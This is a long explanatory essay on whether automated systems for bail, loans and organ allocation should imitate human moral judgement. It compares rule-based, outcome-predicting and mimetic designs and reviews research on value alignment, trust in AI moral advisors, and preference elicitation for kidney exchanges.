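# Should machines copy human moral judgement in bail, loan and other high-stakes decisions?

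## What would it mean for a machine to copy human moral judgement?

Courts, banks and hospitals use automated systems to help decide who waits for trial in jail, who gets a loan and who receives a donated organ. One way to build such a system is to collect the judgements people have made, or say they would make, and design the system so that its decisions match them. This is called *mimicry*, or the mimetic approach. Whether it is a good idea depends a good deal on what the machine copies and what the alternatives are.

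The question took its present form in research on self-driving cars. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (2017), Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues at Osnabrück University in Germany had 105 people drive a virtual car and choose which of two obstacles to hit. The obstacles included people, animals and objects. A model that gave each obstacle a single "value of life" score predicted about 92% of the choices people made when they had four seconds to decide. The researchers argued that a car's ethics should be based on what people do in the same situation, because moral choices depend so heavily on their setting.

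In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million answers to similar dilemmas from website visitors in 233 countries and territories. The respondents were self-selected. The researchers hoped that machines, unlike humans, would "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community settles on, but they also wrote that policymakers need not go along with public opinion.

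Nobody knows how often a driver faces such a choice, but courts and lenders make decisions about people every day and record those decisions. This gives a machine far more to copy.

### What courts and lenders decide

At a bail hearing, held soon after an arrest and before any trial, a judge decides whether the defendant will go home on a promise to return, go home under conditions such as regular check-ins, put up bail (money the defendant loses by not coming back), or wait in jail. According to Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, judges in New York City base this decision on a prediction of whether the defendant would fail to appear in court if released. The paper describes this as a hard task even for judges with long experience. A few weeks in jail can make a defendant lose a job or a home, though no court has yet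 found them guilty. If the judge releases a defendant who then disappears, the case stalls, which also delays any outcome the victim was hoping for.

The law limits judges' discretion over bail. New York's 2019 reform, as a judge recounts in Vital City's *‘A Confusing Mess’*, ended cash bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies. That is a *rule*, because it fixes the result in advance based on the charge alone. For more serious charges, the statute's text, published by the legal website CounselStack, lets the judge release the defendant, impose conditions or set bail, and for some felonies order jail. The statute also contains a *standard*, meaning wording that leaves the result to judgement in each case. Conditions imposed in place of bail must "reasonably assure" the defendant's return, and no statute can specify what is reasonable for everyone.

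A lender decides whether to lend, how much and at what interest. The applicant may need the money for a home or to keep a business going, and a refusal may push them towards more expensive credit. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that lenders rarely leave credit decisions to one person. Several people take part, guided by formal procedures. So the human judgement a machine would copy from a lender's files is already partly the product of a bureaucratic process.

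A refused loan applicant can try another bank, but a defendant has only one court. Barocas and colleagues cite the state's monopoly over decisions of this kind to explain why the law requires government decisions to have a rational basis, which it does not generally require of companies. People still expect reasons from lenders, and few would accept a bank that decided by flipping a coin, even if they could apply elsewhere.

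### Three ways to build the system

The same chapter distinguishes three methods that people group together as automation. Programmers can translate written rules into software, which applies them to each case. They can train a model on past decisions, so that it gives the answer a person would probably have given. Or they can use *outcome prediction*, which means training a model to estimate whether something will happen, such as a missed court date or a default, and basing the decision on that estimate.

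Designers can use the same method to copy human judgement or to predict outcomes. They give a learning program thousands of old cases, each with an answer called a *label*, and the program adjusts itself until its own answers come close to the labels. If the label is "the judge set bail", the result is a predicted judge, a model that forecasts what a judge would decide in a new case. The same case files can instead produce a model that forecasts whether a defendant will miss a court date, if the label is "the defendant missed a court date".

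The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is an outcome-prediction tool used in American courts. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), it uses nine factors to predict three outcomes: failure to appear, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. APPR's table *PSA Factors and Pretrial Outcomes* lists four factors used to predict failure to appear: a charge already pending at the time of arrest, a prior conviction, a missed court date in the past two years, and an older missed court date.

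Daniel, an invented defendant, is 24. Police have arrested him for stealing a bicycle. He has another theft charge pending, one earlier conviction, and two missed court dates in the past year. On both dates he was in hospital with his mother, and both times he went to the courthouse voluntarily the next morning. Suppose three counties have each built their system differently (the numbers are also invented).

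The first county follows a stated rule, a simplified version of New York's: no jail and no cash bail for a nonviolent misdemeanour. The program checks only the charge, so Daniel goes home despite his missed court dates. The second county's system predicts outcomes. Daniel has three of the four warning signs, and 40% of past defendants with a record like his missed a date. The county jails anyone above 35%, so Daniel goes to jail. The third county trained its system on its own judges' rulings, rather than giving it a rule or having it estimate risk. Those judges usually set bail of $2,000 for defendants who had missed court twice, so the system's answer is $2,000. If Daniel can't find the money, he waits in jail.

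Ruth, also invented, is a self-employed caterer who wants $20,000 for a delivery van. Her debt payments already take 44% of her income. A lender with a written limit of 40% turns her down. A second lender, which predicts outcomes, finds that 6% of past borrowers with files like hers defaulted. That is under its limit of 10%, so it lends her the full sum. At a third lender, loan officers have tended to give self-employed applicants about half of what they asked for. A model trained on those decisions offers her $10,000.

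The stated rule was the mildest of the three methods for Daniel and the harshest for Ruth. How mild or harsh each method is depends on who wrote the rule, which outcome the designers chose, and whose decisions were in the files.

A model can copy people's decisions without copying their reasons. Barocas and colleagues give the example of software that learns to match teachers' essay marks by rewarding sophisticated vocabulary. This works reasonably well because better essays tend to use richer words, but checking vocabulary is a poor substitute for checking whether the argument holds together. Ruth's loan officers may have worried about irregular income. If the model picked up only "self-employed", it will also halve the loan of a self-employed dentist whose income never varies. A model can therefore match human decisions closely on the old files and still differ from them on a new kind of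 case.

### Where values enter a prediction

Outcome prediction still involves moral judgement. The label is an event, such as whether Daniel comes to court, but somebody has to decide which events count as harm. The New York judges in Rambachan and Ludwig's account are predicting only failure to appear, while the PSA also covers new arrests. A defendant who always comes to court but is often arrested will look safe on failure to appear and risky on new arrests, and data can't show which measure a court ought to care about.

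The chosen event is often a stand-in, too. Arrests stand in for crimes, but many crimes never lead to an arrest, and police choose whom to arrest. Barocas and colleagues describe a well-known case in which a health system used software to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their needs. Black patients cost less than equally sick white patients because of disparities in who sought and received care, so the software understated how much they would benefit. The usual conclusion is that the developers picked a bad proxy, but Barocas and colleagues raise the possibility that the real aim was to cut costs. In that case, the software predicted what it was meant to, and the problem was the aim itself.

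The *cut-off*, the level of estimated risk at which the decision changes, also reflects a judgement about how bad each outcome is. Let J be the harm of jailing one person until trial, M the harm of one missed court date, and p the estimated chance of a missed date. The average harm from releasing the person is p × M, and the harm from jailing them is J, so jail is the lesser harm only when p is greater than J/M. A county that jails people above 35% is therefore acting as if one missed date were nearly three times as bad as jailing a person until trial. For anyone who thinks jail is worse than a missed date, J/M is above 1, and no risk of a missed date is high enough to justify jail. This calculation is crude (it leaves out new crimes, for example), but every cut-off implies some weighing of this kind, whether or not anyone has written it down. According to the guide to the PSA, courts should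 use a locally developed table to turn scores into release conditions, so the same score can lead to different treatment in different places.

Ruth's lender makes a similar calculation. If it earns $2,000 when she repays and loses $18,000 when she defaults, it breaks even at a default risk of 10%, because a 90% chance of the gain offsets a 10% chance of the loss. The calculation doesn't include what Ruth loses if she is refused.

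Designers must also decide which facts to leave out. Congress has barred American lenders from weighing an applicant's race, sex or marital status, even where these facts would make a forecast of default more accurate. That makes the ban a moral decision rather than a statistical one. The PSA's nine factors include the defendant's age but not income, employment or family ties. A court that counts age has taken a view on whether it matters that people can't choose their age.

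Last, someone has to decide when to make an exception. The count of Daniel's missed dates is two, and it doesn't take the hospital into account. Barocas and colleagues describe an automated assessment for a state-provided caregiver, in which an assessor entered that one person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee. A human official who heard this would see at once that the answer defeats the purpose of the question. Similarly, an applicant can tell a loan officer that there is a mistake in her credit file, but an online form may give her no way to do so. The PSA deals with this by leaving the decision to the judge, who weighs the scores along with other information. An institution could instead refuse all exceptions for the sake of consistency and accept some absurd results, but that choice would also be a judgement about values.

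### Mimetic, anchored and hybrid

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) sort the possible sources of an AI system's values in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*. "Value alignment" usually means the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), they note that the word "values" is ambiguous. It can mean what people in fact find desirable, which researchers can observe, or ethical principles, which in their view no one can establish by observation alone.

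They define a *mimetic* system as one that imitates human activity that bears on values, including preferences, survey results, data on behaviour and the way people talk about right and wrong. An *anchored* system ties the machine's behaviour to intrinsic values, meaning values whose worth does not derive from a deeper value. Their list includes honesty, fairness and health, but not money, because people want money for the sake of other things.

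Their example is honesty. A machine is anchored if its designers program it always to be honest, and mimetic if it is only as honest as the average person. If the average person is dishonest one time in twenty, the mimetic machine will be too. A footnote allows the anchored machine some exceptions familiar from moral philosophy, such as lying to a madman with a gun who comes to the door and asks where your spouse is. So even an anchored machine needs a list of exceptions, and someone has to defend them.

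The mimetic definition covers both what people do and what they say, and these can differ. Sütfeld and colleagues cite an experiment on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley and save five others. About 10% of people endorsed pushing when they read the dilemma as text, but up to 70% pushed in virtual reality. For road dilemmas, however, *How does the method change what we measure?* found only minor differences between text and virtual reality. Still, a designer who wants to copy "human judgement" about bail has to choose between what judges have done and what they, or the public, say they would do.

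A *hybrid* system is an anchored one with a mimetic component. Suppose a man plans to steal a watch from a shop display because he wants it and can get away with it. Under what Kim and colleagues call the generalization principle, the theft is ethical only if he could rationally believe that his reasons would still hold if everyone with the same reasons stole too. He could not, since shops would then install security and he would no longer get away with it. The test comes from the logic of acting for reasons, and no poll could overturn it. But how shops would respond is a question of fact, and Kim and colleagues would accept a poll of what people believe as a first approximation of the answer.

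This idea is stricter than the word "hybrid" suggests. Other researchers had proposed letting a machine learn from observation within ethical limits. Kim and colleagues object that the machine would still merely copy any moral norms it picked up inside those limits, and that what people do cannot by itself show what they ought to do. Hooker (2024) adds the practical worry that a system that learns its values from data may learn unethical behaviour. For courts and lenders, the looser kind of hybrid is probably more useful, in which stated principles set the limits and data about people's judgements or beliefs fill in the rest. This matches what a legislature does when it forbids cash bail for petty charges and leaves the remaining cases to judges.

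These categories do not correspond one-to-one with the three ways of building a system. The third county's system, which gave Daniel $2,000 bail, is mimetic. But a system that follows stated rules is anchored only if the rules rest on an ethical principle, such as "nobody should sit in jail for being poor." The 40% limit that led to Ruth's rejection protects the lender's money, which the paper gives as an example of a value that is not intrinsic. A system that predicts outcomes is neither mimetic nor anchored until someone has chosen which harm to predict and where to set the cut-off. A county could derive its 35% cut-off from a stated principle about liberty. It could also set the cut-off by asking residents how many missed court dates they would accept to spare one person from jail, in which case the system would be copying human judgement.

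## Why would anyone want a machine to judge as people do?

One reason to copy people's judgement is that they will have to live with the result, and a county that asks residents where to set its cut-off has already accepted this. Supporters of mimicry can offer at least four more reasons. They don't all support copying the same people, and one supports copying judgements that nobody has made.

### A say in the values

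People who are subject to a decision should have a say in the values behind it, and a system modelled on their own judgements gives them one. So courts and hospitals should build their systems this way. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) make a version of this argument for hospitals in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They point out that expert committees often hold different values from the community around them, and argue that the public has some right to see its values represented in public hospitals because it pays for them. A hospital that ignores those values may also lose the public's support.

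But people can have a say without anyone copying their judgements. In December 2014 the United States replaced its algorithm for allocating kidneys for transplant after more than a decade of debate and planning, according to the research institute Data & Society. People debated the rules themselves and could still challenge them afterwards. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker in urgent need of a lung, sued the organisation that runs the transplant system, according to Stanford HAI, a university AI institute. The system's territorial rules would have given a lung that became available just across the state border to a New Jersey resident, even one in less severe need. Holman could identify the rule she objected to, which may not be possible for a patient who is ranked low by a model trained on thousands of survey answers.

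The reply is that few institutions can spend ten years on a debate. Data & Society describes most ideas for involving the public in such systems as still being planned. A survey is quicker, and it can reach people who would never attend a hearing. This argument seems right, but it mainly supports copying residents, and a majority of residents may be unfair to a minority. It gives little support to the county whose system learned Daniel's $2,000 bail from its judges' files, unless those judges answer to the public in some way. It gives no support to a lender that copies its loan officers.

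### What nobody wrote down

People often recognise the right answer in a particular case without being able to state a rule that produces it. A learning program can pick up a pattern from cases, so where no one can state a rule, the program should learn from examples instead.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg explain why rules can't settle every case. An absolute rule such as "never lie" fails when a gunman comes to the door looking for his victim. Medical ethicists use principles that allow exceptions, such as respect for autonomy and justice, but these are vague and don't settle which principle takes priority when two conflict. Kidney exchanges, in which patients with incompatible donors swap them, have relied on weights chosen by committee, which *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) calls ad hoc. Some exceptions are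 also hard to anticipate, though easy to write down once someone has thought of them. Many people think that having five dependent children is a reason to give a patient the kidney, but perhaps not if the patient has a conviction for child abuse.

A program that learns from bare examples may be unable to explain its judgements. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine perhaps 1,000 people each describing 100 moral problems in their own words and then judging one another's problems, while a program works out which words predict the verdicts. The program would need a huge amount of data because it would have to consider every word, even "a" and "the". Like the essay-marking software, it might also match people's verdicts without using their reasons. Language models have since eased the shortage of data, because they have already learned from vast amounts of text, but the reasons they give need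 not be the ones that produced the answer. Daniel deserves to know why he is in jail, and telling him that cases worded like his usually ended the same way doesn't explain it.

Designers can respond by giving the program a list of the facts that people consider relevant, so that it learns only how people weigh them. The program then needs fewer examples, and its designers can see how much each fact counted. But someone has to write the list, and Daniel's hospital visits can affect the result only if it includes "reason for absence".

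### Would people accept it?

A court or hospital can't run for long on decisions that people refuse to accept. People can predict decisions that resemble their own and will tolerate them, so a machine that judges as people do has the best chance of being accepted. The main objection is that people may dislike having a machine decide at all, however closely its decisions match theirs.

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, tested something close to this in four studies with 2,604 people. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK answered dilemmas, such as whether to divert poisonous gas away from six patients and towards one soldier, and then read advice attributed to either a human or an AI. They trusted advisers much more when the advice matched their own answer, as the argument predicts. But they trusted the AI less than a human who gave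 the same advice, even after the researchers controlled for agreement. People who agreed with the AI were also less inclined to expect agreement next time than people who agreed with a human. Myers and Everett suggest that people regard good advice from an AI as more of a fluke. If so, people can get the answer they wanted from a machine and still not feel able to predict its next one.

In another of the studies, 189 people compared three advisers without being told which were human. Each adviser said whether a man should smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the people hiding with him. One adviser switched from no to yes when the number in hiding rose from five to 100. Another switched only when the man would use a pillow instead of his hand, and the third said no every time. Participants trusted the third adviser most and thought it most likely to be human, even though their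 own answers matched the first adviser's about as well as the third's. Predictability does seem to earn trust, but an anchored system can be predictable too.

Labelling advice as a machine's can itself make people less likely to choose it. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took dilemmas from a *New York Times* ethics column and compared the columnist's replies with those of GPT-4, a 2023 language model. They showed GPT-4 one of the columnist's replies beforehand so that it would match his style. Among 642 participants, those who had seen no advice preferred the AI in 27.4% of cases. Those who read both replies with the sources named chose the AI's in 46.8%, and those who read them with the sources hidden chose it in 53.7%. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret because the question changed from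 whose advice people would prefer to which advice was more useful. The difference of about seven points between named and hidden sources is better evidence of the label's effect.

People may follow a machine they don't trust. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that participants generally trusted human advisers more than AI but still moved their judgements towards the AI's advice. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett similarly found that language models persuaded people as well as human advisers did in everyday dilemmas, although people rated the humans as more trustworthy. A machine could therefore change what people think about bail without gaining the trust that the acceptance argument depends on.

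People's willingness to have a machine make moral judgements also depends on its job. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked 302 Americans whether a human or an AI would do more to keep a clothing company ethical, on a scale from 0 (human) to 100 (AI). The average was 46.9 when the job was to uphold standards the company had already adopted and 34.5 when it was to decide what the standards should be, so both leaned towards the human. In another of their studies, 299 people preferred an AI to a human for checking that a bank kept to its ethical rules (5.2 against 4.2 out of 7), largely because they suspected it less of ulterior motives. But the scenario had told them that the bank paid its executives according to profits, which gave the humans a reason to cheat. These results are awkward for mimicry because upholding agreed standards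 is the job of an anchored system, while a mimetic system is for cases in which nobody has settled the standard.

People seem more willing to accept algorithms in lending than in the courts. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a 2018 Pew survey in which 56% of Americans considered risk scores for parole unacceptable and 42% acceptable. It also describes a 2024 study in which Americans preferred human judges overall, though members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority group did. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?*, by law professors Bambauer and Risch, describes a survey of about 4,000 people in which 58.4% chose an algorithm to decide on a bank loan, while 56% wanted a person to decide on a traffic fine.

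Supporters of mimicry can reply, with good evidence, that the dislike of machines isn't fixed. When one of Bambauer and Risch's options had a high error rate and the other a low one, 74% of people picked the more accurate one, whether it was human or machine. Rolison, Gooding and colleagues (2024), in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, found that people credited hospital staff with emotion and the ability to think and plan, and computer programs with less bias and fewer errors. People preferred the programs for ranking patients if the programs performed better. Hüholt (2026) found people more willing to hand a moral decision to an AI than to another person. But in an experiment described in Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, participants were generally happier with the decisions people made, even though 64% preferred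 an algorithm to decide their pay for a set of tasks.

Politics also affects opinion. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, the share of Democrats confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. The parties are unlikely to have swapped places because AI decisions came to resemble one side's judgements and not the other's.

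These experiments give the acceptance argument only modest support. Agreement raises trust, but so do accuracy, a lower price and the absence of a motive to cheat, and a machine can have all three without copying anyone. The most direct test would be to have people choose between a copy of human judgement and a system built on stated principles, and none of the experiments did that.

### A judge without bad days

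A judge usually decides cases of a given kind in the same way, but the decisions also vary in ways that relevant differences between the cases don't explain. This variation is called *noise*. A model trained on many decisions learns what the judge usually does, and the noise mostly averages out. The model will therefore treat similar cases more consistently than the judge does.

We can write each bail amount as f + e, where f is the judge's usual figure for similar defendants and e is the effect of the day, which averages zero. If e typically has size s and varies independently from case to case, the average of n similar cases will miss f by about s/√n. For example, if Daniel's judge usually asks for $2,000 but strays by about $1,500 in either direction, the average over 100 similar cases will be off by about $150. But if the judge also adds $400 for anyone from a certain neighbourhood, that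 $400 is part of f, and averaging more cases will not remove it.

This is the main weakness of the argument, since many of the mistakes judges make seem to be habits. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, human judges give too much weight to highly salient information. A machine that copied them would do the same. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes work by Dhami and Ayton (2001), who found that simple decision trees, which consist of a few questions in a fixed order, could accurately model bail decisions in the UK. If judges already follow a short routine, there may be less noise to remove than the argument assumes, and less need for machine learning, because somebody could write the routine down.

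Some of what looks like noise may be good judgement. Suppose one judge hears about Daniel's mother and releases him, while another never asks and sets bail at $2,000. If the court's files don't record the conversation, the two cases look identical, so the model will treat the release as a random departure from the usual figure, and averaging will remove the first judge's leniency along with the effects of judges' bad moods.

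A supporter can answer that a policy inside a model is at least easier to examine and change. An auditor who finds the extra $400 can remove it from the model the same day, which nobody can do with a judge. But the changed model then follows somebody's view of what the judge should have done instead of copying what the judge did.

### The improved copy

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg embrace this consequence. They begin with a kidney transplant surgeon who told them about a decision he had to make at 3 a.m. A car crash had killed a donor, and the surgeon had a few minutes to choose which of his patients would get the kidney, because the odds of a successful transplant were falling. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. An exact copy of his judgement that night would include these defects.

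They argue that a machine should copy the judgement a person would make without ignorance, confusion or bias, which a model can estimate. They say people already accept that these flaws spoil moral judgements, since people complain about them in others. They compare this to Justice Thurgood Marshall's claim in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it, a claim they say later research confirmed.

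Researchers first ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which facts about a patient should affect who gets a kidney. They remove duplicates, clarify vague answers, and add anything ethicists have proposed that the public missed. New participants then check the list. In early results, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count, and the vast majority agreed that race, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about whether to consider a patient's criminal record or the number of children or elderly relatives who depend on the patient.

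Next, participants choose between two patients at a time when the relevant facts conflict, for example when one has waited longer and the other would live longer. They can also ask for a coin flip, which shows which differences they consider too small to matter. A program learns from these choices how each participant weighs the facts, and the researchers test it on choices it hasn't seen.

So far the model only copies people's judgements, so the researchers next try to correct for bias, ignorance and confusion. To reduce bias, they hide facts such as race from participants, then check whether the model still favours one race through related facts such as postcode. To measure ignorance, they give people different amounts of information and see how their choices change. To look for confusion, they describe patients by three, six or nine facts. If someone puts great weight on a fact only when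 there are nine, overload may be responsible, and the model can predict what they would choose without it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that they have not tested all of these corrections.

The surgeon would still make the decision. If he favours patient A and the model of his own corrected judgement also picks A, he can be more confident. If the model picks patient B, he has reason to stop and think, and to consult the ethics committee if there is time. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also propose "Artificial Improved Democracy", which would combine the models of many people to advise on public questions.

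With some corrections, the model is clearly still a copy of the surgeon's judgement, because he can confirm the result himself. The researchers could give him the charts the next morning, after he has slept, and see whether he agrees with the model. Corrections for bias are harder to confirm, because nobody can set aside all their biases on request. The more the researchers correct, the less they can check the model against real people's decisions. The standards of being informed, rational and impartial are stated principles that limit what the model may learn from the surgeon, and they don't come from his choices. The result is therefore a hybrid, which is also what Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call it.

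Somebody must also decide what counts as an error. Suppose a surgeon picks the heavier drinker in 40 of 100 pairs of patients when she sees three facts about each patient, but in only 15 when she sees nine. The extra facts may have overwhelmed her, in which case the model should follow the choices she made with three. Or they may have told her that the heavier drinkers went on drinking after their diagnosis, in which case the choices she made with nine reflect her better judgement. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg concede that confusion may be hard to distinguish from sensitivity to context. Anger raises the same problem, because a participant who ranks a violent offender last may be letting anger distort her judgement, or she may sincerely believe that violence should count. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to settle such disputes by predicting what each side would judge without bias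 or excessive emotion, but they must first decide which reactions are biased or excessive.

Their best reply is that the standards belong to the participants, who said that race and wealth should not count, and that the model's output is only evidence about what is right. This is fairly convincing for the surgeon, who can look at the correction and reject it, but less so for Daniel, who has no say in which of his judge's habits the designers will treat as mistakes. People may also disagree about which habits are mistakes. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), people rated a "fair" algorithm above an ordinary one for both hiring and bail, so they seem to welcome improvement in general. But they judged an "affirmative" hiring algorithm (as in affirmative action) to be less fair than the ordinary one, although its supporters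 would say it corrects a bias.

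## How is a person's moral judgement turned into a model?

Correcting a surgeon's judgement, or combining it with other people's, first requires a model of it. A common method is *preference elicitation*, which means inferring what people value from their choices between described cases. In the kidney surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe, a program uses such choices to fit a weight to each feature of a patient.

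### From choices to weights

Much of this work asks people who should receive a kidney transplant. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) described each patient by four features: the decades of life the transplant would add, the number of dependent children, drinks per day before diagnosis, and serious crimes committed. Each feature had three possible values, giving 81 possible patients. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. The researchers shuffled the order of the features so that participants wouldn't give one more weight just because it was listed first. Two of the pairs included a patient whose life the transplant would shorten, to check that participants were reading.

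Choosing is easier than putting numbers on values. Few people could say how many years of age one dependent child is worth, but most can pick between two patients, and a program can work out the weights from enough of those picks. The usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which treats each pair as a contest between two players. Each patient gets a score s, the sum of the patient's features multiplied by their weights. The chance that the person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

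P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Here e is about 2.718. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A is ahead by 1 point, and 95% if A is ahead by 3 points.

Suppose Helen, an invented nurse, has judged a few dozen pairs, and the program has fitted the weights below (also invented).

| Feature | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | −0.04 per year | 35 years: −1.4 | 60 years: −2.4 |
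| Dependants | +0.5 each | none: 0 | two: +1.0 |
| Drinks per day | −0.3 each | three: −0.9 | none: 0 |
| Score | | −2.3 | −1.4 |

Patient A is 0.9 points behind, so the chance that Helen picks A is 1 / (1 + e^0.9), or about 29%. If A didn't drink, both patients would score −1.4, and the predicted chance of her picking either one would be 50%. The weights also imply trade-offs that Helen may never have thought about. Two dependants make up for 25 years of age, and each daily drink counts against a patient as much as 7.5 more years of age.

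The program looks for the weights that make all of Helen's recorded choices, taken together, as likely as possible. Suppose she picked B, a choice to which the weights in the table gave a 71% chance. If each dependant counted for 1.0, the chance would have been 87%, so this choice favours a higher weight on dependants. Another pair, in which she passes over a father of two for a younger patient, favours a lower one. The more consistently she chooses, the larger the weights are overall. If all of them were doubled, B would still be the likelier choice, but A's chance would fall from 29% to 14%.

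The last step is to test the model on choices that weren't used to build it. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted models to 70% of each person's kidney choices and tested them on the other 30%, repeating this 20 times. A model of Helen's kind, with one weight per feature, matched people's choices on about 90% of the test pairs.

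It can take many questions to model someone's judgement well, and a pair in which one patient is better off on every count reveals very little. Some researchers therefore have the program choose each new pair based on how much it would reveal, given the answers so far. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that this relies on assumptions that may not hold for moral preferences. For example, a program built on the false assumption that every feature has a fixed weight may never choose the pair that would expose the mistake.

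Fixed weights also allow any feature to be outweighed by others. In Helen's table, enough dependants can make up for any age. *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* (Smeele, Chorus and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 277 studies and concluded that conventional models of this type leave out part of moral decision-making. For instance, someone may think that a patient has a right to care even when treating someone else would do more good. Giving a feature a weight of zero captures the view that it shouldn't count, but no finite weight is enough if someone thinks it should settle the matter whatever else is true.

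### The kidney-exchange study

Freedman and colleagues took the method from a survey to a working algorithm. They ran their surveys between autumn 2016 and summer 2017, and the method first appeared in a thesis, Freedman (2017), *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*. Their study is an early version of the approach, and later researchers have changed much of it.

The team first asked 100 people, recruited online, to name four patient characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not to. Age came first, with 80 answers for considering it and 10 against, although the question had used age as an example. Health problems linked to behaviour, such as drinking, came second (53 to 5), and general health came third (44 to 9). The researchers dropped everything below third place, including dependants, which came fourth (18 to 5),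 and criminal record (9 to 4). These counts show what came to people's minds, and the researchers acknowledge that many more might have endorsed criminal record if asked about it directly.

They then gave each of the three remaining features two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. That makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair, which produced 8,092 choices. Participants chose the young, healthy, light drinker in 94.0% of the pairs in which that patient appeared, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4%. Heavy drinking counted against a patient more than cancer did. The young light drinker with cancer was chosen 76.8% of the time and ranked above the young heavy drinker without it.

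Because there were only eight kinds of patient, the researchers could give each one its own score instead of adding up weights for features. Their formula was p_A / (p_A + p_B), which is the same as the one above if p equals e^s. The top patient scored 1.000, the next 0.236 and the last 0.003. The first two scores imply that about 81% of people would pick the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving the first patient four times as important.

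A kidney exchange looks for closed loops of patients and donors in which each donor gives to the next patient. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a type B donor, while two other patients each have blood type B and a type A donor. The first patient can swap with either of the others but not with both, so one of those two will not get a kidney. The standard algorithm's choice between them depends on the software. The revised algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then picks the solution with the highest total score among those that reach this number.

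The scores could therefore break ties but never reduce the number of transplants. In the earlier thesis, Freedman had counted it as an advantage that the public's values could prevail even if that meant one fewer transplant. The later restriction seems right, because the survey's respondents never had to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another.

The researchers compared the two algorithms in 20 simulations of five years each. Both matched about 61.7% of patients. The standard algorithm matched all eight kinds of patient at about the same rate, while the revised one matched the highest-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the lowest. Since the total hardly changed, more matches for young light drinkers meant fewer for other patients.

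Almost all of this fell on the patients who were hardest to match, those with blood type O or a donor with type AB. Other patients did about as well as before because they had plenty of possible swaps. A 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type lost very little, while one with type O lost a good deal. No participant had said anything about blood type. Nobody could have predicted this from the survey answers alone, so there is good reason to simulate such a system before using it.

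The exact scores mattered little. When the team replaced them with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, the matches barely changed. So for breaking ties, the survey's useful result was a ranking of eight kinds of patient, which a committee could have written down itself. Freedman and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors and surgeons to take part, and would give participants expert advice on matters such as the outlook for someone whose skin cancer is in remission.

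### What later studies changed

Freedman and colleagues pooled everyone's choices into one set of scores, as the follow-up *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) notes. Boerstler and colleagues instead fitted a separate model to each participant, which leaves until later how to combine the models.

Cousins and colleagues also fitted models person by person, but let the weight on a feature change with its value. For one participant, the step from no dependants to one mattered much more than the step from one to two. A single weight per dependant can't express this, and interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) suggest that such rules of thumb are common. But the gain in accuracy was small. The new models agreed with people on 90% of unseen pairs in both real datasets, compared with 90% and 89% for models with fixed weights.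 The advantage of the new models is that a participant can look at the curve for dependants and say whether it describes how they think.

In the most recent study, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue that asking people to choose between patients confuses means with ends, so they asked people to choose between results for the whole transplant system instead. In one example, the second option raised survival on the waiting list from 53.5% to 67.4% over a year, but meant 95 fewer transplants and a lower transplant rate for patients from poor communities. The 26 participants, recruited from academic communities, answered about 40 questions each. Out of a total weight of 1, they gave an average of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list and 0.04 to the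 distance a heart has to travel.

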